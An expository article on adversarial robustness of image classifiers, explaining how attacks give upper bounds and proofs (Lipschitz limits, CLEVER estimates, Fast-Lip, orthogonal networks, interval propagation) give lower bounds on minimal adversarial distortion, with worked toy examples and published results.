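# Lower bounds on adversarial distortion and what they say about real defences

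## Minimal adversarial distortion, and how it is bounded from both sides

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the usual demonstration, an image classifier puts two pictures in different classes even though a person sees no difference between them. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks are vulnerable to such changes, and they have proposed many defences. The natural measure for judging a defence is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer, called the minimal adversarial distortion of the input. Researchers usually can't compute it exactly for networks of practical size, but they can get an upper bound from a successful attack and a lower bound from a mathematical proof.

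### Classifiers, norms and pixels

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. (A last step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities without changing their order.) The margin over a competing class is the predicted class's logit minus the competitor's. The prediction changes once any of these margins falls below zero.

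The size of a change depends on how one measures it. For a change δ with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d, two norms dominate the literature:

- ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary Euclidean length;
- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single coordinate.

The size of an adversarial change means little unless the norm and pixel scale are also given. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. On that scale, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, about 0.031, moves each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps. This is a common budget for attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all, so changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

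Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the minimal distortion of an input x₀ as the smallest norm over all its adversarial examples:

Δ(x₀) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ for which x₀ + δ and x₀ receive different predicted classes.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also require the changed input to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. They count an attack as successful when the prediction differs from the true label. For a correctly classified input, that label is the original predicted class. Dropping the valid-image rule gives the attacker more options and cannot raise the minimum distortion, so a lower bound proved without the rule also holds with it.

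Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, call the choice of distance a difficult question and use norms for consistency with earlier work. The threat model is the stated set of changes an attacker may make, most often every change up to a size ε in one norm. A bound applies only to changes in that set.

### A case with an exact answer

Take a classifier with two input features, both between 0 and 1, and two classes, A and B. Its logits are

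f_A(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 and f_B(x) = −x₁ − x₂ + 2.2.

At the input (0.5, 0.6) the logits are 1.8 and 1.1, so the model predicts A with a margin of 0.7. The margin at any point is the difference between the two logits, which is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.2.

If an attacker may change each feature by at most ε, lowering x₁ by ε reduces the margin by 3ε and lowering x₂ by ε reduces it by 4ε, so no permitted change can reduce it by more than 7ε. The margin therefore stays positive as long as ε is below 0.1, which proves that 0.1 is a lower bound on the distortion. An attack gives the upper bound. Subtracting 0.1 from both features gives the point (0.4, 0.5), where the margin is exactly zero, and any further step in the same direction produces class B. The minimal distortion is therefore at most 0.1. The two bounds are equal, so the minimal ℓ∞ distortion is 0.1.

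In the ℓ2 norm, the attacker does best by moving perpendicular to the boundary. The weights (3, 4) have Euclidean length 5, so the distance is 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the attacker reaches the boundary at (0.416, 0.488). In general, for two linear logits, the minimal distortion is the margin divided by the Euclidean length of the weight difference for ℓ2 changes, or by the sum of its absolute values for ℓ∞ changes. With more than two classes, it is the smallest of these values over all competing classes.

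The pair (3, 4) is also the gradient of the margin, the rate at which the margin changes with each feature. Gradients are also used to explain predictions. An attribution gives each input feature a score that is meant to express how much it contributed to the prediction. A saliency map is the attribution given by the gradient of a class score with respect to the input; for class A here it is (2, 3). In a linear classifier, the explanation and the distance to the boundary are computed from the same few numbers, which makes a link between good explanations and robustness seem plausible. But the gradient of a neural network changes from point to point, so its value at the input does not determine how far away the boundary is. Proving a bound on that distance requires some limit on the slope over a whole region.

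Both bounds can also be correct but loose. Attacking the toy classifier by changing x₁ alone requires a change of 0.233, which is a valid upper bound but more than twice the true minimum. If we know only that neither weight in the margin exceeds 5, we can prove a lower bound of 0.7/10 = 0.07. The gap between 0.07 and 0.233 comes partly from the weak attack and partly from the proof's limited information about the weights, and we can't tell from the two bounds alone how much each contributes.

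### How wide the gap is for real networks

This ambiguity was present in early work. *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Peck, Roels and colleagues, 2017) derived such bounds for neural networks and checked them on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2017), a reviewer objected that the adversarial examples in the experiments were several orders of magnitude larger than the bounds. The reviewer thought the bounds might be too loose, or the attack, a quick one-step method, might be too weak to come near the true minimum. Stronger attacks would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

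On a small enough network, a verifier can find the true minimum distortion. Carlini and colleagues trained a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and ran a verifier called Reluplex on it. Given a distance, Reluplex either proves that no adversarial example lies within it or returns one. Each search began with a range from zero to the distance of an adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows gradients to look for the smallest successful change. Each call to Reluplex then moved one end of the range, until the two ends were within 0.001 of each other. They ran 90 searches in the ℓ∞ norm, one for each of nine wrong target classes on ten images, and 38 finished. In those, the distance averaged 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the true minimum, and the average improvement was about 12%. In some cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what the attack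 had found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.

The lower bounds from proofs were looser than the upper bounds from attacks. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact minimal distortions for small MNIST networks and compared them with the lower bounds that faster methods could certify. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best of these bounds was less than half the true value. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) measured the whole gap between certified bounds and the distortions found by a strong attack, using ten MNIST digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack distortions. For networks trained to improve the certificate itself, the factor was below 1.5. This evidence suggests that most of the gap comes from loose lower bounds, but it is limited to small networks,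 few images, and attacks that worked well.

A verification method is sound if it never certifies an input for which an attack within the threat model exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every input for which no such attack exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a method that certifies nothing is sound, and zero is always a valid lower bound. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the difference in terms of the outputs a network can produce under permitted changes. A complete verifier computes their exact range, while one that is sound but incomplete computes valid limits that may be too wide.

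Complete verification is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in network size. Li, Xie and Li (2020) report in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete one would certify. They also distinguish deterministic certificates from probabilistic ones, which may wrongly certify a vulnerable input with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. A complete verifier with a time limit is incomplete in practice, because when it stops without an answer, the input may be vulnerable or merely hard to certify.

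### A failed attack proves nothing

With a budget of 0.2, the one-feature attacker in the toy example finds no adversarial example, although changing both features by just over 0.1 would produce one. Much of the history of defences consists of mistaking this kind of failure, on a larger scale, for robustness.

A few attacks recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that moves every pixel in the direction that raises the model's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the result back inside the permitted region. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks, two of them variants of PGD, with no settings to tune. An adaptive attack targets a particular defence and is designed with full knowledge of how that defence works.

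Adversarial training, the best-known defence, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The goal is low loss under the worst permitted change, but nobody can find that change reliably, so training uses the change found by an attack such as PGD instead.

There is some proof that adversarial training works. In the 35 cases where the search finished for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of their tiny network, Carlini and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the mean minimal distortion from 0.039 to 0.165. No future attack can change that result for those cases. In 7 of the 35, however, the adversarially trained network had the smaller minimal distortion, by 12.8% on average.

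Most defences have never had such a check, and reported robustness has tended to fall when defences are retested. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but two of them, and more than 10% lower for 13. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that such attacks cannot be automated.

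One cause of these failures is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients cause attacks and estimates to give misleading results even though adversarial examples remain close by. Multiplying both logits of the toy classifier by 1,000 leaves every prediction and distortion unchanged, but it brings the probability of class A at (0.5, 0.6) so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to step. Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 model, where dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective.

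*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, while staying within each defence's claimed threat model. Signs of masking include one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and attacks that still fail when the permitted change is unlimited. Designers continue to overlook these signs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests would have exposed significant masking in a recent defence. The defence's loss surface was full of spikes and became much smoother when the evaluators switched off the model's randomness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that such defences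 exploit weaknesses in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

It therefore matters which kind of robust accuracy a paper reports. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it is proven to classify correctly under any change up to a stated distortion. The true value lies between them. Tjeng and colleagues computed it exactly for one MNIST classifier with ℓ∞ changes up to 0.1. The model correctly classified 95.89% of the digits after a PGD attack, an earlier method certified 94.18%, and the exact figure was 95.62%. PGD's estimate was further off at a larger distortion limit. For a network of the same design, trained against changes up to 0.4, accuracy under PGD was 60.78% but the exact figure was 51.02%, so PGD missed an adversarial example for nearly one digit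 in ten.

### Which way a "lower bound" points

The bounds from the same experiments are reversed in the original paper, because Tjeng and colleagues report adversarial error, the share of inputs that are misclassified or open to attack. PGD gives the lower bound on this error, 4.11%, and the certificate gives the upper bound, 5.82%.

| Quantity | An attack gives | A proof of robustness gives |
|---|---|---|
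| Minimal adversarial distortion | upper bound | lower bound |
| Robust accuracy | upper bound | lower bound |
| Adversarial error | lower bound | upper bound |
| Worst-case change in the output | lower bound | upper bound |

A high lower bound on distortion is good for the defender, but a high lower bound on adversarial error is bad, and some theoretical work proves lower bounds on error that hold for every possible classifier. The last row of the table gives the convention used in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025). The paper measures robustness by how far a permitted change can move the model's output, so its lower bounds come from attacks and its upper bounds from certificates. An upper bound on distortion requires a successful attack of that size or smaller, but Weng and colleagues print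 the final inequality in their definition the wrong way round.

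## Lower bounds from the margin and the slope of the classifier

If there is a proven limit on how steeply the margin can fall anywhere near an input, the input must move at least a certain distance before the margin reaches zero. That distance is a lower bound on the minimal distortion. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) used this reasoning in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* to derive what they describe as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs.

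### From a limit on the slope to a bound on the distortion

Let c be the predicted class at an input x, let j be a competing class, and write g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) for the margin between them. An attacker moves from x to x + δ. Adding up the small changes in the margin along the straight line between the two points gives

g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ) · δ dt.

The dot product ∇g · δ multiplies each entry of the gradient by the change in that coordinate and adds the results. Hölder's inequality limits its size:

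|∇g · δ| ≤ ‖∇g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, which means that the q-norm of a vector is the largest dot product it can have with any change of p-norm 1. With a Euclidean budget, an attacker does best by moving straight against the gradient, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to ε does best by changing each by the full ε in the harmful direction. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so the dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + … + |v_d|. For the toy classifier's gradient (3, 4), the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ1 norm is 7, the same divisors that gave its exact distances.

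Now suppose that ‖∇g‖_q is at most L at every point within distance R of x. The number L is then an upper limit on the local Lipschitz constant of g, the steepest rate at which g changes anywhere in that region. If δ is no longer than R, the whole line lies inside the region, and

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖_p.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖_p is below g(x)/L. No change smaller than

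min( g(x)/L, R )

can therefore put class j ahead of class c. The smallest of these values over all competing classes is a lower bound on the minimal distortion. Since the bound holds for every choice of R, one can try several and keep the best result. A larger region raises the cap R but usually raises L too.

Hein and Andriushchenko proved this bound for classifiers whose logits have continuous gradients. That excludes most modern networks, which use the ReLU function max(0, u) and so have kinks where the gradient jumps. Weng and colleagues proved the bound from Lipschitz continuity alone and extended it to ReLU networks, using one-sided slopes at the kinks.

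The formula is a certificate only if L meets several conditions:

- L must be at least as large as the true steepest slope. If it is too small, the bound comes out too large and may promise safety where an attack exists.
- The limit must hold throughout the region, including at points that look nothing like a real image. It may leave out points with pixel values outside the valid range, because an attacker can't use them.
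- It must apply to the difference between the two logits. Adding the slopes of the separate logits gives a valid limit but often a wasteful one. If we add the same steep function to every logit, for instance, every margin stays as it was while each logit becomes steep.
- The gradient must be measured in the dual norm. For ℓ∞ changes to the toy classifier, dividing the margin of 0.7 by 5 instead of 7 gives 0.14, although a change of just over 0.1 is enough to flip the class. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values the ℓ1 norm of a gradient can be 55 times its ℓ2 norm, so the same mistake could be far more serious.

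### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

A classifier with a single input z shows what can go wrong. Let its margin be

g(z) = 1 − 0.1z − 10·max(0, z − 0.1)

and take the input z = 0, where the margin is 1. Up to z = 0.1 the margin falls at a rate of only 0.1. Beyond that point it falls at a rate of 10.1, and it reaches zero at z = 2/10.1, or about 0.198. To the left of the input the margin only grows, so the minimal distortion is 0.198.

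The linearised distance is the margin at the input divided by the norm of the margin's gradient there. Here it is 1/0.1 = 10, about fifty times the true distance, because the slope at z = 0 does not reflect how the margin changes after the kink at 0.1. The linearised distance can also be too small, when the margin is steep at the input and flattens further out.

The sound bound uses the steepest slope in the region. With R = 0.2, the limit L is 10.1 and the bound is 1/10.1, or about 0.099. With R = 0.1, the region stops at the kink, so L is 0.1 and g/L is 10 again. The cap then reduces the bound to 0.1, the largest value the formula can give for this input.

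The bound is half the true distance because the proof applies the steepest slope to the whole path, even though the first half is nearly flat. Dividing the margin by the average slope between the input and the boundary, 5.05, would give exactly the true distance, 0.198. An average of this kind appears in an intermediate step of Hein and Andriushchenko's proof, but they replace it with the maximum over the region because nobody knows in advance which path leads to the boundary.

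The gradient at the input can contribute to a real bound if something also limits how quickly the gradient changes. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, worked this out for networks with smooth activation functions. If b is the norm of the gradient at the input and a limits the curvature of g throughout the region, then

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖²,

and solving for the point where the right-hand side reaches zero gives the lower bound

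min( (−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x))) / a, R ).

As *a* shrinks towards zero, the first term approaches the linearised distance *g(x)/b*. A modest amount of curvature lowers the bound a great deal. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of 0.1, the linearised distance is 10, but allowing curvature of up to 2 reduces the bound to 0.95. The difficulty is finding a valid *a*, as it is with *L* in the simpler formula.

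### Estimating the slope by sampling

Computing the margin takes one run of the network, but finding the steepest slope requires maximizing over a region with thousands of dimensions. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. Weng and colleagues estimated it instead, with a score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

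CLEVER draws random points from the ball of radius R around the input and computes the norm of the margin's gradient at each. In the published experiments, it drew 500 batches of 1,024 points for every image and target class, with R = 5, and kept the largest gradient norm from each batch. The true maximum over the ball is probably larger than all 500 values, so CLEVER extrapolates. According to a theorem in extreme value theory, the maxima of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distributions. One of them, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper endpoint. CLEVER fits a distribution from this family to the 500 maxima and uses its upper endpoint as the estimate of L. The score is min(g(x)/L, R), with this estimate in place of a proven limit.

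The method is fast enough for large networks, which exact verifiers such as Reluplex can't handle. Weng and colleagues applied it to three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On Inception-v3, one of the three, the average ℓ2 score for attacks aimed at a random class was 0.466, and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average distortion of 0.595. The fitted distributions passed a standard goodness-of-fit test on nearly all images.

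For up to a quarter of the Inception-v3 images, however, the score was larger than the distortion of an adversarial example the attack had found. That distortion is an upper bound on the minimal distortion, so for those images the score was not a lower bound, though Weng and colleagues point out that the differences were fairly small. The share of wrong scores could be higher, since a score may be below the distortion one attack found but above the true minimum.

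Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case where CLEVER's error can be arbitrarily large. He put a staircase function, which rounds each input value to one of 255 levels, in front of an ordinary vulnerable network. The rounding barely affects the predictions. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so random sampling almost surely finds only zero gradients, and CLEVER gives the model an extremely high robustness score. The theorem doesn't apply to a function with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired.

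He also warned that computer rounding can reduce a saturated unit's gradient to zero, even if the unit's mathematical formula is smooth. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a high score can't tell a robust model from a failed measurement. In summary, he cautioned against treating an estimate of a bound as an actual bound.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* replies that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, and samples many points around the input, which makes it likely to escape a small patch of masked gradients. Weng and colleagues also restricted its intended use to designers who know how their own model processes an input. Such a designer can treat a staircase function as the identity when computing gradients, a technique that attackers already used against such defences. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two kinds of input processing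 that mask gradients. For the class the network ranked second, the masking no longer inflated the CLEVER score, which averaged 0.142 without processing, 0.102 with coarser colour levels and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

This reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about and can remove. It doesn't address masking that nobody has noticed, or explain the Inception-v3 images, where no defence was present. The weakness comes from estimating the slope by sampling. A lower bound on distortion requires an upper limit on the slope, but the largest slope in a sample is only a lower limit on the steepest slope in the region. Extrapolation raises this estimate, but isn't guaranteed to raise it enough.

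Sampling can fail even without a staircase. Suppose that z in the earlier example is one coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image and that the margin depends on nothing else. With 3,072 coordinates, a point sampled uniformly from a ball of radius 1 almost never moves far along any one of them. The typical value of z is about 0.018, and only about one point in 70 million has z above 0.1, where the slope is steep. With 512,000 samples, the chance of hitting the steep part is below 1%. If every sample misses it, every sampled gradient has norm 0.1, the estimated distance is 10, and the cap reduces the score to 1, which is about five times the true distance of 0.198. An attacker who follows the gradient, however, reaches the steep part directly. At the published setting of R = 5, about one sample in eight would land there and the score would be correct, but if the kink were moved from 0.1 to 0.5, sampling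 would miss the steep part again.

### Proven limits on the slope

The oldest way to get a valid L is to bound how much each layer can stretch distances and multiply the bounds. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch them by at most 6. For ℓ2 changes, the factor for a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. For ℓ∞ changes, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. ReLU has a factor of 1 in both norms. The product takes little computation and holds for every input, so the cap R is no longer needed.

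The product of the layer norms is usually far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, if the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse, the two together leave every input unchanged. The true Lipschitz constant is then 1, but the product of the norms is 100. Multiplying the norms means assuming that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

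Even an exact global constant would overstate the slope around many inputs. As Hein and Andriushchenko observe, an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between classes. The sharp transitions determine the global constant, which then applies even to inputs far from them. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a local limit on the slope for networks with one hidden layer. Within a ball of radius R, the input to each hidden unit can change only by a limited amount, so the unit's slope stays within a known range. The resulting limits were up to eight times smaller than those from global constants. The method doesn't extend easily to deeper networks, because the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately.

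*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a practical version for several layers, called Fast-Lip. It first computes a range for the input of every neuron under the permitted changes, using the linear relaxation explained under "Lower bounds computed layer by layer". A neuron is always on if its range is entirely positive, always off if its range is entirely negative, and uncertain otherwise. Each entry of the gradient is a sum of contributions from the neurons that are on. If the neurons that are always on contribute 2 to some entry, and two uncertain neurons would contribute 3 and −1, the entry must lie between 1 and 5. Fast-Lip carries these ranges through the layers, takes the largest absolute value for each entry, and uses the dual norm of the resulting vector as L.

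The resulting bound is proven but pessimistic, because it assumes the worst combination of neurons for each gradient entry separately, even though no single point may produce all these combinations together. The average ℓ2 distortions that Weng and colleagues report for 100 images with random target classes show that the bound becomes more pessimistic as networks get deeper.

| Network | Product of layer norms | Fast-Lip | CLEVER (no proof) | Attack |
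|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.402 | 0.590 | 1.284 | 1.878 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.102 | 0.270 | 1.244 | 2.039 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.177 | 0.065 | 1.423 | 1.892 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.640 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | 0.586 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.0003 | 0.0041 | 0.515 | 0.973 |

The attack distortion is about three times the Fast-Lip bound for the shallowest network and about 240 times the bound for the deepest. CLEVER stays within a factor of two of the attack distortion for every network, which makes it more informative for comparing models, but it is not a certificate. In two of the six networks, the crude product gives a larger lower bound than Fast-Lip. The true local constant can never exceed the global one, so this happens because Fast-Lip's upper bound on the local constant is too loose. Both lower bounds are valid,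 so a user can take the larger.

In the ℓ∞ norm the product does much worse. On the three-layer MNIST network, its average bound is 0.00007, compared with 0.012 for Fast-Lip. On a network with two layers of 20 neurons, where Reluplex could compute the exact minimal distortion, the average was 0.078 and the average Fast-Lip bound was 0.027.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified local Lipschitz constants for balls of radius 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256 around MNIST digits, and turns each one into a candidate distortion. Each constant is valid only inside its own ball, so each candidate is capped at that ball's radius. Of the two networks compared, the robustly trained one had smaller Lipschitz bounds at every radius, and attacks on it failed more often.

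### What layer norms cannot express

A natural response to a loose bound is to train the network to tighten it, for example by penalising large layer norms. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) examined how much this can achieve in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*.

Huster and colleagues first showed that a small Lipschitz constant isn't an obstacle in itself. If any two training examples with different labels are more than a distance c apart, there is a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c that classifies all of them correctly and withstands every change smaller than c/2. For 95% of the CIFAR-10 images they checked, the nearest image of another class was at least 0.392 away in the ℓ∞ norm. Half of that is 0.196, more than six times the usual attack budget of 8/255. The function measures the distance to the nearest stored example, and they expect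 it to do badly on new images. But its existence shows that the training data alone don't force certificates to be small.

Huster and colleagues found that the product of layer norms can overstate the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. The absolute value function |x| has a slope of −1 or 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but in the ℓ∞ norm the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, so the product is 2. They proved that no ReLU network that computes |x| has a smaller product. If a network's layer norms multiply to k, then along any line through the input space, the total change in slope plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends is at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the sum is 4 and k must be at least 2.

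Each additional turn in the function makes the bound looser. A zigzag with ten turns that never rises or falls faster than 1 needs a product of at least 11, so the certified distance is at least 11 times smaller than the function's true slope would allow. Training with a penalty on this product therefore pushes the network towards functions with few turns, which reduces accuracy. In experiments on MNIST, raising the penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but after a point it only reduced accuracy. Adding layers helped little.

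The proof covers ℓ∞ changes. The paper extends the result to ℓ2 in a single line by assuming that a matrix's ℓ2 norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This isn't true in general, because a column of two ones has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √2, so the ℓ2 case would need a separate argument.

Limiting two layers jointly improves on this. One can search for the combination of active neurons that gives the steepest overall slope, which for |x| is the correct value of 1. But the search can include combinations that never occur, and Huster and colleagues gave an example of a function with slope 1 for which the joint limit is 2. They concluded that the field needed networks that could represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant while keeping the computed limit tight.

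### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

The most successful way around these problems has been to limit the network's Lipschitz constant by design, before training. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such designs and gives the usual certificate. An input change of ℓ2 size r can move the logit vector by at most r. The most damaging move lowers the top logit and raises its rival by r/√2 each, so the margin falls by at most √2·r. The certified distance is therefore the margin divided by √2, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

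With the Lipschitz constant fixed, training only has to produce large margins. Scaling up an ordinary network's weights enlarges its margins but raises the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the lower bound doesn't improve. When the constant is fixed, a network can raise a margin only by making better use of the distance between inputs.

Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A layer that only avoids stretching vectors could still shrink them in some directions, and over many layers this would make the margins tiny. Orthogonal layers prevent this, and their norms multiply to exactly 1. The choice of activation matters for the same reason. *LipNeXt*, a design from January 2026, applies the absolute value to some of its channels and leaves the others unchanged. The absolute value loosened the bound for a ReLU network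 by a factor of two, but here it is a basic component with constant 1.

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation, because earlier designs rebuilt each matrix from unconstrained parameters using matrix inversions or long series expansions. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead multiply each matrix by a small rotation at every training step. Because the rotation is small, a few terms of a series approximate it well. Once per pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. They also removed the convolutions, the sliding filters that most image classifiers use to combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that such a filter, acting on a single channel with wrap-around edges, preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and possibly change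 its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels sideways and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. These changes reduced the computation enough to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

Their results are the highest certified accuracies at nearly every distortion in their comparison of Lipschitz-based networks. The table compares them with those of BRONet, a 2025 network that was the strongest earlier network at a distortion of 36/255. All figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images, and the first column of results shows accuracy without any attack.

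| Model and training data | No attack | ℓ2 up to 36/255 | up to 72/255 | up to 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, original images | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, original images | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Generated images from a separate model add about eight points of certified accuracy at the smallest distortion, more than the change of network does. They also prevent a form of overfitting in which making LipNeXt larger raises ordinary accuracy but lowers certified accuracy. The ranking of networks depends on the distortion too. Using only the original images, an older design, AOL, certifies 49.0% at 108/255, more than LipNeXt, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

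On ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images at a distortion of 36/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, BRONet certifies 37.6% when trained, like LipNeXt, without generated images, and 40.7% with them. The improvement is clearer at a distortion of 1, where a LipNeXt network trained for that distance certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network they list. However, LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy then drops to 41.0%. Larger models may raise these figures. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at distortion 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but making it deeper stopped helping after 64 layers.

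The certified distances are small in pixel terms. An ℓ2 change of 36/255 can alter one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. The certificate therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.65/255, while the common attack budget on that dataset is 8/255.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the certificate itself. Brau and colleagues explain when it would be exact for a two-class network with a single score that is zero on the boundary. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its absolute value never exceeds the distance to the boundary. It equals that distance only if the score changes at a rate of 1 all along the shortest path to the boundary. If the slope is lower anywhere on that path, the certificate is smaller than the distance. Signed distance classifiers are designed to meet this stricter condition, so their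 certificate equals the minimal distortion. A margin-based certificate also does not show whether the prediction is right. A network that is confidently wrong about an image has a large margin there, and the certificate guarantees that it will stay wrong under every small change.

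## Lower bounds computed layer by layer

A verifier can compute a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer, instead of limiting the network's slope. Suppose an attacker may move the input anywhere within a distance ε. For every neuron in the first layer, the verifier computes a range that contains all the values the neuron can take on those inputs. It uses these ranges to compute ranges for the second layer, and continues until it has a lower limit on the margin over each competing class. If all these limits are positive, no input within ε changes the prediction, so ε is a lower bound on the minimal distortion. If any limit is zero or negative, there may be an attack, or the ranges may just be too wide.

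A binary search, like the one Carlini and colleagues ran with Reluplex, then looks for the largest radius that passes this test. Ten tests shrink the search interval about a thousandfold. Every radius that passes is a valid lower bound, so stopping early only loosens the bound.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods. Let its margin be

g(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

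and take the input x = 0, where the margin is 1. To the right of the input, both neurons grow at the same rate and the margin stays at 1. To the left, it falls steadily, reaches zero at x = −1 and remains there. If we count a tie as a changed prediction, the minimal distortion is exactly 1.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, stores only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. With x between −ε and ε, and ε at most 1, the first neuron outputs a value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and the second a value between 0 and ε. The margin is the first minus the second, so it is at least

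(1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε.

This is positive only when ε is below 0.5, so intervals certify a radius of 0.5, half the true distance. (Dividing the margin by the product of the layer norms gives the same answer.)

The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's value at x = −ε with the second neuron's value at x = ε, and no single input produces both. In a deep network the same thing happens in every layer where neurons share inputs, so the ranges tend to grow with depth.

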